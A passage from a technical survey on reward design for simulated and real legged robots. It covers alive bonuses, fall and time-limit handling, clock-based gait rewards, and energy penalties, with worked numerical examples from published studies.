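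Falls still made the updates erratic. Late in training, a small change to a good policy could make the humanoid fall early and lose the rest of the episode's reward. By iteration 300, the returns varied so much that an unscaled update would have been a thousand times larger than at the start. Mania and colleagues solved this by dividing each update by the standard deviation of the returns.

Other algorithms respond differently to tasks with falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) compared four algorithms. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, had the highest average score on Hopper and Walker2d but the lowest on HalfCheetah, a running task that ends only at a time limit. DDPG, which reuses old data, had the opposite results. HalfCheetah is also more stable than Hopper, so these averages can't isolate the effect of the bonus or the fall rule.

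Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, cite both papers for the observation that a bonus can trap some algorithms in a local optimum. They then trained policies on a PyBullet version of Walker2d with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, ten times each, using TD3, another algorithm that reuses old data. To compare the policies fairly, they left the bonus out of the test scores.

A bonus of 1, PyBullet's default, gave clearly the best policies. Without a bonus, training got stuck on falling forwards, which presumably earns some reward for speed before the episode ends. With a bonus of 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward.

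This doesn't make 1 the right value in general. The effect depends on the size of the other terms and on the algorithm, since Mania and colleagues needed no bonus. Reda and colleagues used one robot and one algorithm, and they caution that more realistic simulations may give different results.

Reda and colleagues found that policies that output target joint angles get stuck standing still more easily than policies that output torques, because a constant set of targets is enough to hold a standing pose and collect the bonus. Most policies for real legged robots output target angles. On Walker2d, where the problem was worst, they first trained the policy from a wider range of starting poses, then returned to the normal start once it had a basic gait.

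Current benchmarks still combine a bonus with a fall rule. Until version 5, Humanoid gave the bonus on every step, even when the torso was outside the permitted height range. According to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, giving it only inside the range speeds up learning. The same announcement explains how to load models of real robots into these tasks and advises changing the height range for each one. Its example for OP3, a small humanoid, uses 0.275 to 0.5 metres. Under the default range, OP3 would count as fallen from the first step.

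A narrow range also restricts posture. The example for ANYmal allows 0.48 to 0.68 metres, so a deep crouch ends the episode. The example for the Go1, a smaller quadruped, allows 0.195 to 0.75 metres. ManiSkill, another set of simulated robot tasks, also ends its standard humanoid task when the torso leaves an acceptable range, according to its *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*.

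### Clipping the total at zero

Some designers replace any negative total reward with zero, as Bohlinger and colleagues did for their quadruped. A policy early in training that would have earned −0.5 a step then earns 0 whether it falls or stays up, so it no longer gains by falling, but it also doesn't gain by staying up until some of its steps have a positive total.

An alive bonus also preserves the difference between bad and worse steps, which clipping at zero removes. With a bonus of 1, total rewards of −0.5 and −3 become 0.5 and −2, whereas clipping turns both into 0.

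Clipping negative totals to 0 can also favour motion that concentrates its penalties in short bursts, such as a hard landing. Suppose the task terms add 1 at each of two steps. If each step also incurs a penalty of 1, both totals are 0 and the clipped sum is 0. If the same total penalty of 2 falls on one step instead, that step's total is −1, which clipping raises to 0, while the other step's total is 1. The clipped sum is then 1. This effect is inferred from the formula, not from an experiment. A designer can check for it by logging each step's total before clipping.

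### Time limits

An episode can also end because time runs out. A robot that is still walking well when time runs out at step 1,000 has not failed, and on hardware it would keep walking. The training code needs to treat a timeout differently from a fall.

The difference appears in the target that the critic learns to predict. For algorithms such as TD3, the target for one step is

y = r + γ × (estimated return from the next state)

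After a fall, the estimated future reward is zero because no more reward will follow. At a time limit, the code should keep the estimate as if the episode had continued, which is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step and never falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, its true return is 100. If the code treats the time limit like a fall, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100, and the return with 69 steps left is about 50. The policy and critic usually don't observe the time, so the critic receives very different targets for the same walking pose, depending on when it occurred in the episode.

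Reda and colleagues credit Pardo and colleagues (2018) with showing, in experiments with PPO, the need to bootstrap at time limits. In their own tests with TD3, bootstrapping improved results significantly, most of all on HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which reach the time limit more often than the other robots. Bootstrapping after a fall would be a mistake, because it would remove the loss of future reward that discourages falling.

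### The same bias in learned rewards

The sign of the reward also matters when a network computes it. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert demonstration, and the policy earns more reward when D is higher. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is always positive, while another, log D, is always negative. If the discriminator can't tell the policy from the expert, D is 0.5, and each step earns 0.69 under the first formula and −0.69 under the second. At a discount factor of 0.99, continuing forever is worth +69 or −69, and ending the episode is worth 0.

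In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call these effects survival bias and termination bias. In one experiment they fixed D at 0.5, so the reward contained no information about the expert. With the negative formula, the policy still learned to complete their simpler grid-world tasks, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode.

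A positive reward causes the opposite problem in tasks that end on success. Jena and colleagues consider a policy that copies the expert until just before the last step, then alternates forever between an expert move that earns a reward and another move that earns nothing. For any discount factor above 0.618, this loop has a higher return than finishing the task. At 0.99, its return is about 50 times the reward for the final step.

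These biases can make an imitation algorithm look better than it is. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tiny test tasks in which the policy can either continue or end the episode. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the +1 task and did worse than random on the −1 task. A third implementation succeeded on the −1 task and failed on the +1 task. In a walking task, a bias towards long episodes could be mistaken for successful imitation, because staying upright is much of the task.

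One remedy, which Jena and colleagues attribute to Kostrikov and colleagues, is to learn a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of assuming it is zero. Jena and colleagues found that this works less well when episodes can end in either success or failure. They propose the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when the policy resembles the expert and negative when it doesn't. This reward did better than the older formulas in grid worlds with several possible endings, but they tested it with only three seeds and no robots. They also assume that the policy can already copy most of the expert's moves. A policy early in training, whose every move looks unlike the expert's, would earn a negative reward at each step and could again gain by falling.

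### The humanoid that travelled on its hips

The rule that ends an episode can also define the task. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Batra and colleagues removed the height cutoff that ended a simulated humanoid's episodes. Batra's group used an algorithm that collects many ways of moving, sorted by the fraction of time that each foot touches the ground, and had assumed that a fraction of zero was impossible. Without the cutoff, the humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air. Its feet almost never touched the ground.

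Much of the definition of "walking" comes from the cutoff that ends an episode. In Gymnasium's Humanoid task, for example, none of the speed, action and contact terms specifically rewards using the feet or staying upright. Only the height range, which controls both the alive bonus and the end of the episode, keeps the torso off the floor.

Sun and colleagues describe such cutoffs as loose constraints, meaning that the best policy would respect them anyway. The hip-gliding humanoid doesn't disprove this, because Batra and colleagues were searching for unusual foot contact, not for the highest reward. Whether an ordinary optimiser would produce hip-gliding depends partly on when the bonus is paid. If a designer switches off termination in version 5 of Humanoid, a robot with its torso below 1 metre loses the bonus of 5 per step and would have to move 4 metres per second faster to make up for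 it. The older rule paid the bonus at any height, so the robot would lose nothing.

Even with the cutoff, the gait remains open. A humanoid can hop or drag one leg and still keep its torso above a metre.

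## Clock-based rewards that prescribe a gait

One way to prescribe a gait is to reward the policy for following a footstep schedule. A clock that runs from 0 to 1 over each stride, then resets, sets when each foot should be in the air or planted. The reward penalises a foot for pressing on the ground when it should be in the air, or for moving when it should be planted. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues built such a reward for the biped Cassie in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (2020), and several later clocks for humanoids and quadrupeds derive from it. They wanted a middle way between imitating a recorded motion, which leaves the policy little freedom, and rewarding only forward motion, which can produce a different gait in every training run.

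### How the clock scores each foot

A walking foot alternates between swing, when it travels through the air, and stance, when it stays planted. In swing it moves fast and carries no load. In stance it carries load and stays still. Siekmann and colleagues therefore penalise force on the foot during swing and ignore its speed, then penalise its speed during stance and ignore the force. Each term has the form

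Rᵢ(s, φ) = cᵢ · Iᵢ(φ) · qᵢ(s)

where φ is the clock's phase and s is the robot's state. The measurement qᵢ is the foot's force or speed, squeezed into the range 0 to 1. The indicator Iᵢ is 1 while the term applies and 0 otherwise. The coefficient cᵢ is −1 for a penalty and 0 for a quantity to ignore.

The two measurements are 1 − exp(−F²/100) for a force F and 1 − exp(−2v²) for a speed v. If F is in newtons, a load of 20 N on a swinging foot incurs a penalty of 0.98, so brushing the ground is penalized almost as much as standing on it. A planted foot that slides at 0.5 metres per second incurs a penalty of 0.39.

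Siekmann and colleagues smooth the switch between the two penalties, because a hard switch would make the reward jump at the moment of landing. They treat the start and end of each phase as slightly uncertain, model each with a bell-shaped distribution wrapped around the cycle, and use the expected value of Iᵢ. Near a boundary, one penalty fades out while the other fades in. They found that this smoothing made learning more stable.

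Two offsets, θ_L and θ_R, shift the schedule for the left and right feet. The expected reward for a biped is

C_force(φ + θ_L) · q_force,L + C_force(φ + θ_R) · q_force,R + C_speed(φ + θ_L) · q_speed,L + C_speed(φ + θ_R) · q_speed,R

C_force is close to −1 in swing and 0 in stance, and C_speed is the reverse.

For example, a cycle might last 0.8 seconds, with swing in the first half and stance in the second. The left foot has an offset of 0, and the right foot has an offset of 0.5 for walking and 0 for hopping. The table shows what the reward penalises.

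| Phase | Time | Walking: left foot | Walking: right foot | Hopping: both feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | lift-off: force and speed, half each | landing: force and speed, half each | lift-off: force and speed, half each |
| 0.25 | 0.2 s | force | speed | force |
| 0.5 | 0.4 s | landing: force and speed, half each | lift-off: force and speed, half each | landing: force and speed, half each |
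| 0.75 | 0.6 s | speed | force | speed |

The swing ratio, the share of the cycle that a foot spends in swing, separates walking from running. With an offset of 0.5 and a swing ratio of 0.4, both feet are on the ground for 0.08 seconds twice in each cycle. With a ratio of 0.6, both feet are in the air during those periods instead, which makes the gait a run. Offsets between 0 and 0.5 give a gallop, and skipping needs four phases per foot instead of two.

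The policy also has to receive the clock as an input, here as one sine wave per foot plus the phase ratios. Otherwise the same pose would earn different rewards at different times, for a reason the policy couldn't observe.

The formula has no terms for foot height, step length or joint angles, so the policy can choose them. It also doesn't penalize a foot held still in the air during stance, because it has no force term for that phase. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) fixes this by adding a reward for load on the supporting foot.

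### Gaits on Cassie

Siekmann and colleagues got Cassie to walk, run, gallop, hop and skip on hardware. A single policy could stand and switch between all of these gaits except skipping, but training it required reward terms beyond the clock-based ones. When both the offsets and the swing ratio varied during training, some policies responded to a hop command with a lopsided walk. The team therefore added a penalty on the distance between the feet that applies only to hopping, along with an extra term for standing.

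In outdoor tests of transfer, Cassie had no cameras to sense the terrain. It hopped on and off a sidewalk, walked with one foot on a curb, changed gaits on a sloping road, and ran down five steps. These are filmed demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report the number of attempts or falls, so they show that the gaits can transfer but not how reliably.

### Four legs and adjustable gaits

On a quadruped, the same method needs four offsets. The table gives them as fractions of a cycle.

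| Gait | Front left | Front right | Rear left | Rear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot (diagonal pairs) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pace (same-side pairs) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bound (front and rear pairs) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pronk (all together) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) makes the gait an input to the policy, so an operator can change it without retraining. The policy, which controls a Go1 quadruped, takes step frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width, foot-swing height and three timing offsets that generate all the patterns above. Training draws these settings at random and rewards the policy for matching them.

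With so many extra penalties, a policy might earn more reward by falling early. Margolis and Agrawal avoid this by multiplying the task reward by exp(0.02 × the sum of the penalties). A penalty sum of −50 reduces the task reward to 37 per cent, but no sum can make it negative.

The policy trained only on flat ground and was then tested in simulation on randomly placed platforms up to 16 centimetres high. On average, trotting robots stayed up for 88 per cent of the 10-second episode, pacing robots for 87 per cent, and pronking and bounding robots for 82 per cent. A policy trained without any of the gait terms stayed up for 83 per cent, about half a second less than trotting. That policy also lacked the terms for body height and foot swing, so trotting's gain can't be credited to the clock alone.

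The adjustable settings had more obvious effects on the real robot. It climbed stairs and curbs with a high foot swing, crawled under a 22-centimetre bar with a low body, and withstood shoves with a wide stance, but a person had to choose the setting each time. The policy with gait terms also tracked velocity less well on flat ground than the policy without them, especially when running and turning fast at the same time.

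### Gait terms without a clock

Softer terms describe how the feet relate to one another and leave the tempo to the policy. A synchrony term for two feet that should move together can compare how long each has been in the air (a) and on the ground (g):

exp(−[(a₁ − a₂)² + (g₁ − g₂)²]/σ)

For feet that should alternate, the term compares one foot's time in the air with the other's time on the ground. A trot needs the term for synchronized feet within each diagonal pair and the term for alternating feet between the pairs. These formulas don't set the length of a stride, so the policy can speed up or slow down without losing reward.

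A penalty on air-time variance constrains the gait even less. If three feet swing for 0.3 seconds and the fourth for 0.1, the variance is 0.0075 s², and it is 0 if all four swing for the same time. The penalty discourages limping, but a trot, a pace and a pronk all score the same.

For bipeds, the gait term can simply count the feet on the ground. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) trained the humanoid Digit with rewards for velocity and orientation only, and it hopped on both feet. Adding any one of several terms, including a clock or a reward for body height, made it walk instead. They preferred a reward of 1 whenever the robot had exactly one foot on the ground at some point in the last 0.2 seconds, because it was the most reliable and needed no tuning. They still added an air-time term because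 the robot otherwise stepped too often.

*Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* also uses no clock. It rewards long single-foot stances based on the shorter of the standing foot's contact time and the swinging foot's air time.

One argument for the stricter schedule is that learned gaits often have an irregular rhythm, which makes them hard to use on real machines, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots*. They go further than a clock and reward the robot for following joint movements from a gait planner.

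### Uneven ground and pushes

A fixed clock sets the landing time regardless of the terrain. If an obstacle stops the foot early, or soft ground lets it sink, the contact no longer matches the schedule. Singh, Morisawa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this makes robots less robust. Their robot is HRP-5P, a heavy, life-sized humanoid, and their standard clock has a 2-second cycle. In an alternative version, the policy has one extra output that moves the clock forwards or backwards by up to 0.125 seconds at each control step.

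In simulation, both policies lasted an average of 9.9 out of 10 seconds over 4-centimetre bumps, the largest used in training. At 7 centimetres, the policy with the adjustable clock lasted 8.5 seconds and the one with the fixed clock lasted 7.0. But the adjustable clock mostly ran fast, with cycles averaging 1.55 seconds on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. Singh and colleagues didn't test a fixed clock at that rate, so quicker steps may explain some of the gain.

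They ran only the fixed clock on the robot, because the adjustable clock's motion was less predictable and early checks suggested a larger sim-to-real gap. With the fixed clock, the robot crossed indoor blocks, a mattress and foam in six of nine trials, and walked about 25 metres on a paved street and 30 metres on grass.

An adjustable clock has since worked on another full-size humanoid. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy choose its step frequency from a map of the ground under the robot. The robot stepped faster on flat ground as the commanded speed rose, and slowed down on stairs. It weighs 55 kilograms, and it climbed 20-centimetre stairs and crossed a 46-centimetre gap. When the researchers removed the clock, training stalled on easier terrain. This is evidence that a clock helps,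 but they didn't test a fixed-frequency clock, so we don't know how much adjusting the frequency contributes.

Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, use an adjustable frequency on a 68-kilogram quadruped that must keep walking after a motor loses power. They leave the damaged leg out of the clock term so the reward doesn't penalise contacts the robot can't avoid. They tested the real robot only on flat ground.

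In *Contrastive Representation Learning for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), the policy controls the foot offsets as well as the clock frequency. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) instead uses a formula that shortens the step period as the commanded speed rises. *GaitSpan* (2026) reports that speeding up the clock of an already trained policy changed a walking robot's rhythm but didn't produce reliable fast gaits beyond the speeds in its training.

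A push raises the same problem as a bump, because the step that prevents a fall may come at the wrong time for the clock. Van Marum and colleagues tested this on the real Digit by using a falling weight to pull the robot by a rope, with a force of 79 to 214 newtons for 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. Their policy with the single-foot reward withstood forward and backward pulls better than a policy trained with a clock. Under sideways pulls, the single-foot policy was inconsistent, sometimes withstanding a strong pull but failing a weaker one.

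They then retrained it with simulated pushes closer to those in the test, and it passed every trial. They report no such retraining for the clock policy, so the perfect score is stronger evidence about the training pushes than about the clock. The clock policy also kept closer to the commanded speed. When commanded to move at 1 metre per second, it averaged 1.04 on hardware, compared with 1.13 for the single-foot policy.

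### Stepping when the robot should stand

If the clock keeps running at a zero command, the robot loses reward by standing still. In the multi-gait reward of Siekmann and colleagues, the foot terms have a weight of 0.4. With the walking schedule in the table above, a standing robot always has load on a foot that should be in swing, so it would lose about 0.4 at every time step. Marching in place in time with the clock avoids most of this loss and adds at most 0.3 from the three smoothness penalties combined. According to van Marum and colleagues, many learned controllers for bipeds have no standing mode and walk in place instead.

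Clock-based rewards usually handle standing by changing the gait schedule. Siekmann and colleagues represent standing as a swing ratio near 0, which also switches off the force, foot-speed and velocity terms. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* extends the double-support phase, when both feet are on the ground, to the whole cycle. *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) does much the same whenever the command is close to zero, so it needs no separate standing term. Gravina and colleagues reset the phase when the command is near zero.

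Van Marum and colleagues object that a reward for keeping both feet down penalises the step a robot needs after a push. It also encourages a stopping robot to put its feet down in the nearest position instead of the most stable one. During standing, they instead give a constant foot-contact reward, whatever the feet do, and rely on the other terms to reward standing still. In their one-second turning test, the clock policy drifted furthest from its starting place, which they attribute to the sudden change in the clock signal when the robot switches from standing to walking.

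Switching off the clock doesn't stop every kind of marching. In *No More Marching*, Dugar, Gadde and colleagues (2025) studied short moves, such as a humanoid turning and stepping to a table a metre away, and found that robots made these moves in many small, shuffling steps. They blame velocity tracking rather than the clock. Two of their baselines used van Marum's clock-free walking controller and still marched, which supports this explanation.

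Their constellation reward replaces the velocity command with a target position and heading. It imagines a ring of points fixed to the robot, and the same ring placed at the target. The error d is the mean squared distance between matching points, which works out as

d = (distance to target)² + 2I(1 − cos Δ)

Here Δ is the heading error and I is the mean squared distance of the points from their centre. The reward is exp(−0.2d). They used a ring of 1-metre radius, so I is 1. A robot that is 1 metre away but facing the right way scores 0.82, one that is in place but 90 degrees off scores 0.67, and one with both errors scores 0.55, the product of the other two.

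Dugar and colleagues found that policies trained with separate rewards for position and heading tended to fix one error and then the other, in a stop-and-turn motion. The ring replaces the weight between the two rewards with a radius, which is easier to choose. A smaller radius makes heading matter less, and one near the robot's stride length worked well. The reward still uses van Marum's style terms, including foot air time.

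In simulation, the policy took 33 per cent fewer steps and used 37 per cent less energy than a tuned version of the manufacturer's controller. It also took about 36 per cent fewer steps than a learned policy that sent velocity commands to the older walking controller. The controllers differ in their whole design as well as the reward, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the constellation. On the real Digit, the policy succeeded in about 90 per cent of 72 trials. Most failures were falls, particularly on longer moves with large turns.

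## Energy penalties and the gaits they produce

A clock-based reward fixes when each foot should land. Some researchers instead leave the timing open and penalise energy use, expecting an economical gait to emerge, as it seems to in animals. The resulting gait depends heavily on how they define energy and how much weight they give the penalty.

### What counts as energy

Papers use the word for several quantities. For a joint with torque τ and speed q̇, the main ones are:

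- Squared torque, τ², the usual effort penalty in walking rewards.
- Mechanical power, τq̇, the rate at which the joint does work. It is negative when the joint brakes, as when a leg yields on landing.
- Positive power, max(0, τq̇), which ignores braking. *Hybrid Zero Dynamics Control for Bipedal Walking* (2023) uses it on the assumption that motors lose no heat and can't recover energy.
- Electrical power, which adds the heat lost in the motor windings to the mechanical power. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, compute the heat as τ²R/(r²k²), where R is the winding's resistance, r the gear ratio and k the torque per ampere.

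A crouching robot shows why energy penalties differ. Suppose each of its four knees holds a torque of 20 newton-metres. The table's illustrative figures use the hip-motor constants of Tytan, a 52-kilogram quadruped from ETH Zurich, and assume that the battery recovers 30 per cent of braking power.

| Motion | Sum of squared torques | Mechanical power | Positive power | Electrical power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
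| Holding the crouch | 1,600 | 0 W | 0 W | 152 W |
| Rising at 1 rad/s | 1,600 | 80 W | 80 W | 232 W |
| Sinking at 1 rad/s | 1,600 | −80 W | 0 W | 128 W |

A penalty on mechanical power is zero when a robot holds a crouch, because its joints aren't moving, even though holding the crouch drains the battery. A penalty on squared torque accounts for that effort but doesn't distinguish rising from sinking. Using a single weight for squared torque also treats every joint as if it had the same motor and gearing. The gear ratio of Tytan's knee varies from 0.8 to 9 as the leg bends, so the heat produced for a given knee torque varies more than a hundredfold.

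A penalty on signed power rewards the robot for braking, because braking power is negative. Tan and colleagues penalised the absolute value of Minitaur's total power, which still lets one motor's braking cancel another's pushing. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) take the absolute value at each joint, which prevents this cancellation.

Even the electrical formula can predict savings that don't appear on the real robot. In *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion*, Nai, You and colleagues (2025) measured the battery current of a Go1 quadruped. They fine-tuned a walking policy in simulation, once with a heat-plus-mechanical formula and once with a network that predicts battery current from torques and joint speeds. After subtracting the robot's idle consumption, the best formula-trained policy saved 5 to 12 per cent of the power, depending on speed,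 and the best network-trained policy saved 24 to 28 per cent. Among the formula-trained policies, larger predicted savings tended to go with smaller real ones, and many policies used more power than before fine-tuning. The gap between the two methods may also reflect selection on the real robot, because the network method chose the policy that performed best there after each of four rounds and could continue training from it. All the power measurements came from one robot on flat ground.

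### Cost of transport

Power alone makes slow walking look efficient. Cost of transport corrects for speed and weight:

cost of transport = P / (m·g·v)

A 12-kilogram robot that uses 100 watts at 1 metre per second has a cost of transport of 100 / (12 × 9.81 × 1) = 0.85. If it uses 70 watts at 0.5 metres per second, its cost of transport is 1.19. The slower walk draws less power but uses 140 joules per metre instead of 100.

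Figures from different papers are comparable only if P covers the same things. Kordos and colleagues count only mechanical work at the joints and report 0.28 for a simulated Go2, a successor to the Go1. Bjelonic and colleagues measured battery drain while ANYmal walked around a running track and got 1.27. Computers and sensors accounted for 0.50 of this, the motors' power electronics for 0.24 and locomotion for 0.53, so the share that a better gait could reduce is less than half of the total. An earlier policy scored 1.86, but on an older model of ANYmal and on a warmer day. The team credits the improvement largely to straighter knees, which need less torque to carry the body, and says an accurate simulator made this gait possible.

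### Horses and the cheapest gait

In 1981, Hoyt and Taylor measured the metabolic energy that horses used in each gait at different speeds. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at intermediate speeds and galloping at high speeds, and horses tended to change gait near the speed where another gait began to use less energy. Ponies switch from walk to trot at about 2 metres per second and from trot to gallop at 4 to 5 metres per second, according to *A Review of Biomechanical Gait Classification*.

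Energy may not fully explain gait transitions. *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions* lists peak forces and stride regularity as rival explanations, and notes that the energy account may not always hold for humans.

### Three speeds, three gaits

Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, tested the idea on the A1, a 12-kilogram quadruped. Their reward, for a commanded forward speed v*, was

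r = −20|vₓ − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04 Σ τq̇ + 20v*

The first three terms penalise the wrong forward speed, sideways motion and turning. The fourth penalises signed mechanical power, and the last is an alive bonus. Each of three speeds had its own policy, trained with the same reward weights on slightly uneven simulated ground.

| Command | Gait | Energy per metre | Same gait, planned | Speed on the robot |
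|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | walk, feet landing one by one | 30.7 | 87.0 | 0.396 m/s |
| 0.9 m/s | trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 0.914 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s | bounce, in the air for about half of each cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 | 1.714 m/s |

The energy figures come from simulation and are presumably in joules, though the paper gives no unit. The "planned" column is for a conventional controller that follows a preset footfall pattern and doesn't optimise its leg swing for energy, so part of the saving was to be expected. With the same controller, each preset gait used the least energy in a different speed range.

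The policies produced the same footfall patterns on the real A1 without further training. The speeds are averages of three trials, and the fastest policy ran 14 per cent faster than commanded. The robot also kept trotting with a 1-kilogram load of two water bottles, twice the largest load in its training.

Without the energy term, every policy tapped its feet at high frequency, and one simulated robot fell off the terrain after four seconds. The team considered the tapping unfit for hardware because it could burn out the motors. When the reward included the energy term, torque, foot slip and several other quantities that designers usually penalise separately also decreased during training.

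For rough ground, they trained a policy on sharper bumps, with friction and load varying much more widely. On rocks and shifting planks, the real robot roughly kept to a walk, but its steps no longer formed a regular cycle, and obstacles cut some swings short. They compare this to animals, whose steps are also irregular on natural ground. The demonstration shows that the policy could adapt its steps, but they did not compare it on that terrain with a policy trained without the energy term.

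### When standing still is optimal

An energy penalty can make standing still the best policy. Suppose the commanded speed is 1 metre per second, σ in the tracking kernel is 0.25, and the energy penalty has weight w per watt. Suppose also that the robot uses an illustrative 100 watts to walk at exactly that speed and 20 watts to stand.

Walking earns 1 − 100w

Standing earns exp(−1²/0.25) − 20w = 0.018 − 20w

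Walking wins while 0.982 > 80w, so w must be below about 0.012. In general, the limit is

w < (1 − exp(−v²/σ)) / (P_walk − P_stand)

The limit is much lower for a policy that can't walk properly yet. If its first steps reach 0.2 metres per second and use 60 watts, they earn only 0.06 more tracking reward than standing but use 40 watts more, so they score higher than standing only while w is below about 0.0015. A designer can therefore start with a small penalty and raise it. Kordos and colleagues raise theirs linearly over 12,000 training iterations, while Bjelonic and colleagues halve the remaining distance to the full penalty about every 500 iterations.

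The reward of Fu and colleagues makes standing much less attractive. Their speed penalty is proportional to the error, so a small gain in speed adds as much reward at a standstill as near the target. A motionless robot earns 0 because the alive bonus cancels the speed penalty, while walking at the target speed v* earns 20v* − 0.04P, where P is power. Walking therefore earns more than standing if it uses less than 500 joules per metre, and their gaits used under 100. The robot still went through a phase of standing still during training before it started to move.

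### Adapting the weight to speed

The limit on w changes with the command because both the power and the tracking reward change. The table applies the formula above to illustrative walking powers, again with 20 watts for standing. The last column shows the result when the penalty is divided by v² + 1, where v is the commanded speed. Bjelonic and colleagues use this adjustment because losses grow roughly with the square of speed.

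| Command | Walking power | Limit on a fixed weight | Limit when divided by v² + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 45 W | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 m/s | 70 W | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 1 m/s | 100 W | 0.012 | 0.025 |
| 2 m/s | 300 W | 0.004 | 0.018 |

A fixed energy-penalty weight of 0.005 works at speeds up to 1 metre per second, but at 2 metres per second it makes standing still optimal. Lowering the weight to 0.003 fixes this, but saving 10 watts during a slow walk then adds only 0.03 to the reward, which may be too little to change the gait. Dividing the penalty by v² + 1, where v is speed, raises the limit on how large the weight can be before standing still becomes optimal at high speed. The limit barely changes at 0.2 metres per second, where standing still loses little tracking reward.

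Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, divide power by the robot's actual speed. Their energy reward is

exp(−Σ|τ||q̇| / (1000|vₓ| + 500|ω|))

where ω is the turning rate. The robot in the cost-of-transport example would score 0.90 at 1 metre per second and 0.87 at 0.5, so the slower walk scores lower despite using less power. Both this reward and the velocity reward lie between 0 and 1, which makes them easier to balance.

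With an energy weight of 1, a single policy on a real Go1 changed gait as its commanded speed rose. It walked with four separate footfalls up to about 0.4 m/s, then moved its legs in diagonal pairs, and above 1.7 m/s it trotted with all feet briefly in the air. Earlier, when Fu and colleagues trained one policy at random speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, so they had to start training by having the policy imitate their three separate policies.

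With an energy reward weight of 0.5, the simulated robot used much more energy than with a weight of 1. With a weight of 1.5, it stopped moving when the commanded speed exceeded 1.9 metres per second. A motionless robot uses no mechanical power because its joints are not moving, so the robot may have kept a high energy reward by stopping.

In 2026, Kordos and colleagues returned to an energy weight that doesn't depend on speed. Their policy follows commands up to 1.6 metres per second but trots at every speed. They suggest this may be because the penalty isn't divided by distance.

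### Is an efficient gait a natural one?

The best evidence that an energy penalty improves a gait comes from training the same robot with and without it. Kordos and colleagues did this in simulation, with twelve training seeds for each version. Adding the penalty changed a bounding gait into a trot and cut the cost of transport from 1.18 to 0.28, though the terrain the robot mastered was somewhat less difficult. On a real Go2, the trotting policy completed a course with 10- and 20-centimetre steps and a ramp in four of five attempts, and the bounding policy in none. The bounding robot had no feet on the ground for about a quarter of the time, which made it more sensitive to delays. Liang and colleagues also got a bouncing gait at every speed when they removed the energy reward and kept the other terms.

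But the three studies disagree on which gait is efficient at a given speed.

| Speed | Fu and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Kordos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | four-beat walk | four-beat walk | trot |
| 0.9 m/s | trot | walk in diagonal pairs | trot |
| 1.5 m/s | bounce | trot | trot |

The energy formula may explain part of the difference at 1.5 metres per second. A bouncing robot's motors absorb energy at each landing and supply it at take-off. Fu and colleagues penalised signed power, in which the two largely cancel, as if the motors were springs. The other teams penalise both. This is only a guess, because the robots and the rest of the training also differ.

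All of these gaits were trained with limits or penalties beyond the energy and speed terms. Fu and colleagues ended an episode if the body dropped below 28 centimetres or tilted too far, and they kept the joint targets close to a standing pose. Liang and colleagues found that an energy term alone was not enough and added penalties for collisions, joint limits, jerky output and body tilt. Kordos and colleagues limited torque, joint motion and tilt. When they removed these limits but kept the energy penalty, cost of transport rose to 1.53, higher than with the limits but no energy penalty, because the policy exploited errors in the simulator.

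The gait that uses the least energy also depends on the body. Usherwood (2019), in *An extension to the collisional model of the energetic cost of support*, derives a condition, based on the length of the back and how mass is distributed along it, under which trotting saves energy by keeping the body from pitching. A robot with other proportions may not save energy by trotting. Even a simulated horse in *Muscle-Driven Predictive Physics Simulations of Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Horse*, which changed from walking to running near the expected speed, usually used a pace or a tölt, a four-beat running gait, instead of a trot.

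Some robots learned to move in clearly odd ways. When Fu and colleagues trained on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs produced unnatural, unstable gaits despite the energy penalty. Kordos and colleagues removed the terrain map from their policy's inputs, and the robot learned to hold one leg far in front of its body to feel for obstacles.

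## Smoothness penalties and jitter

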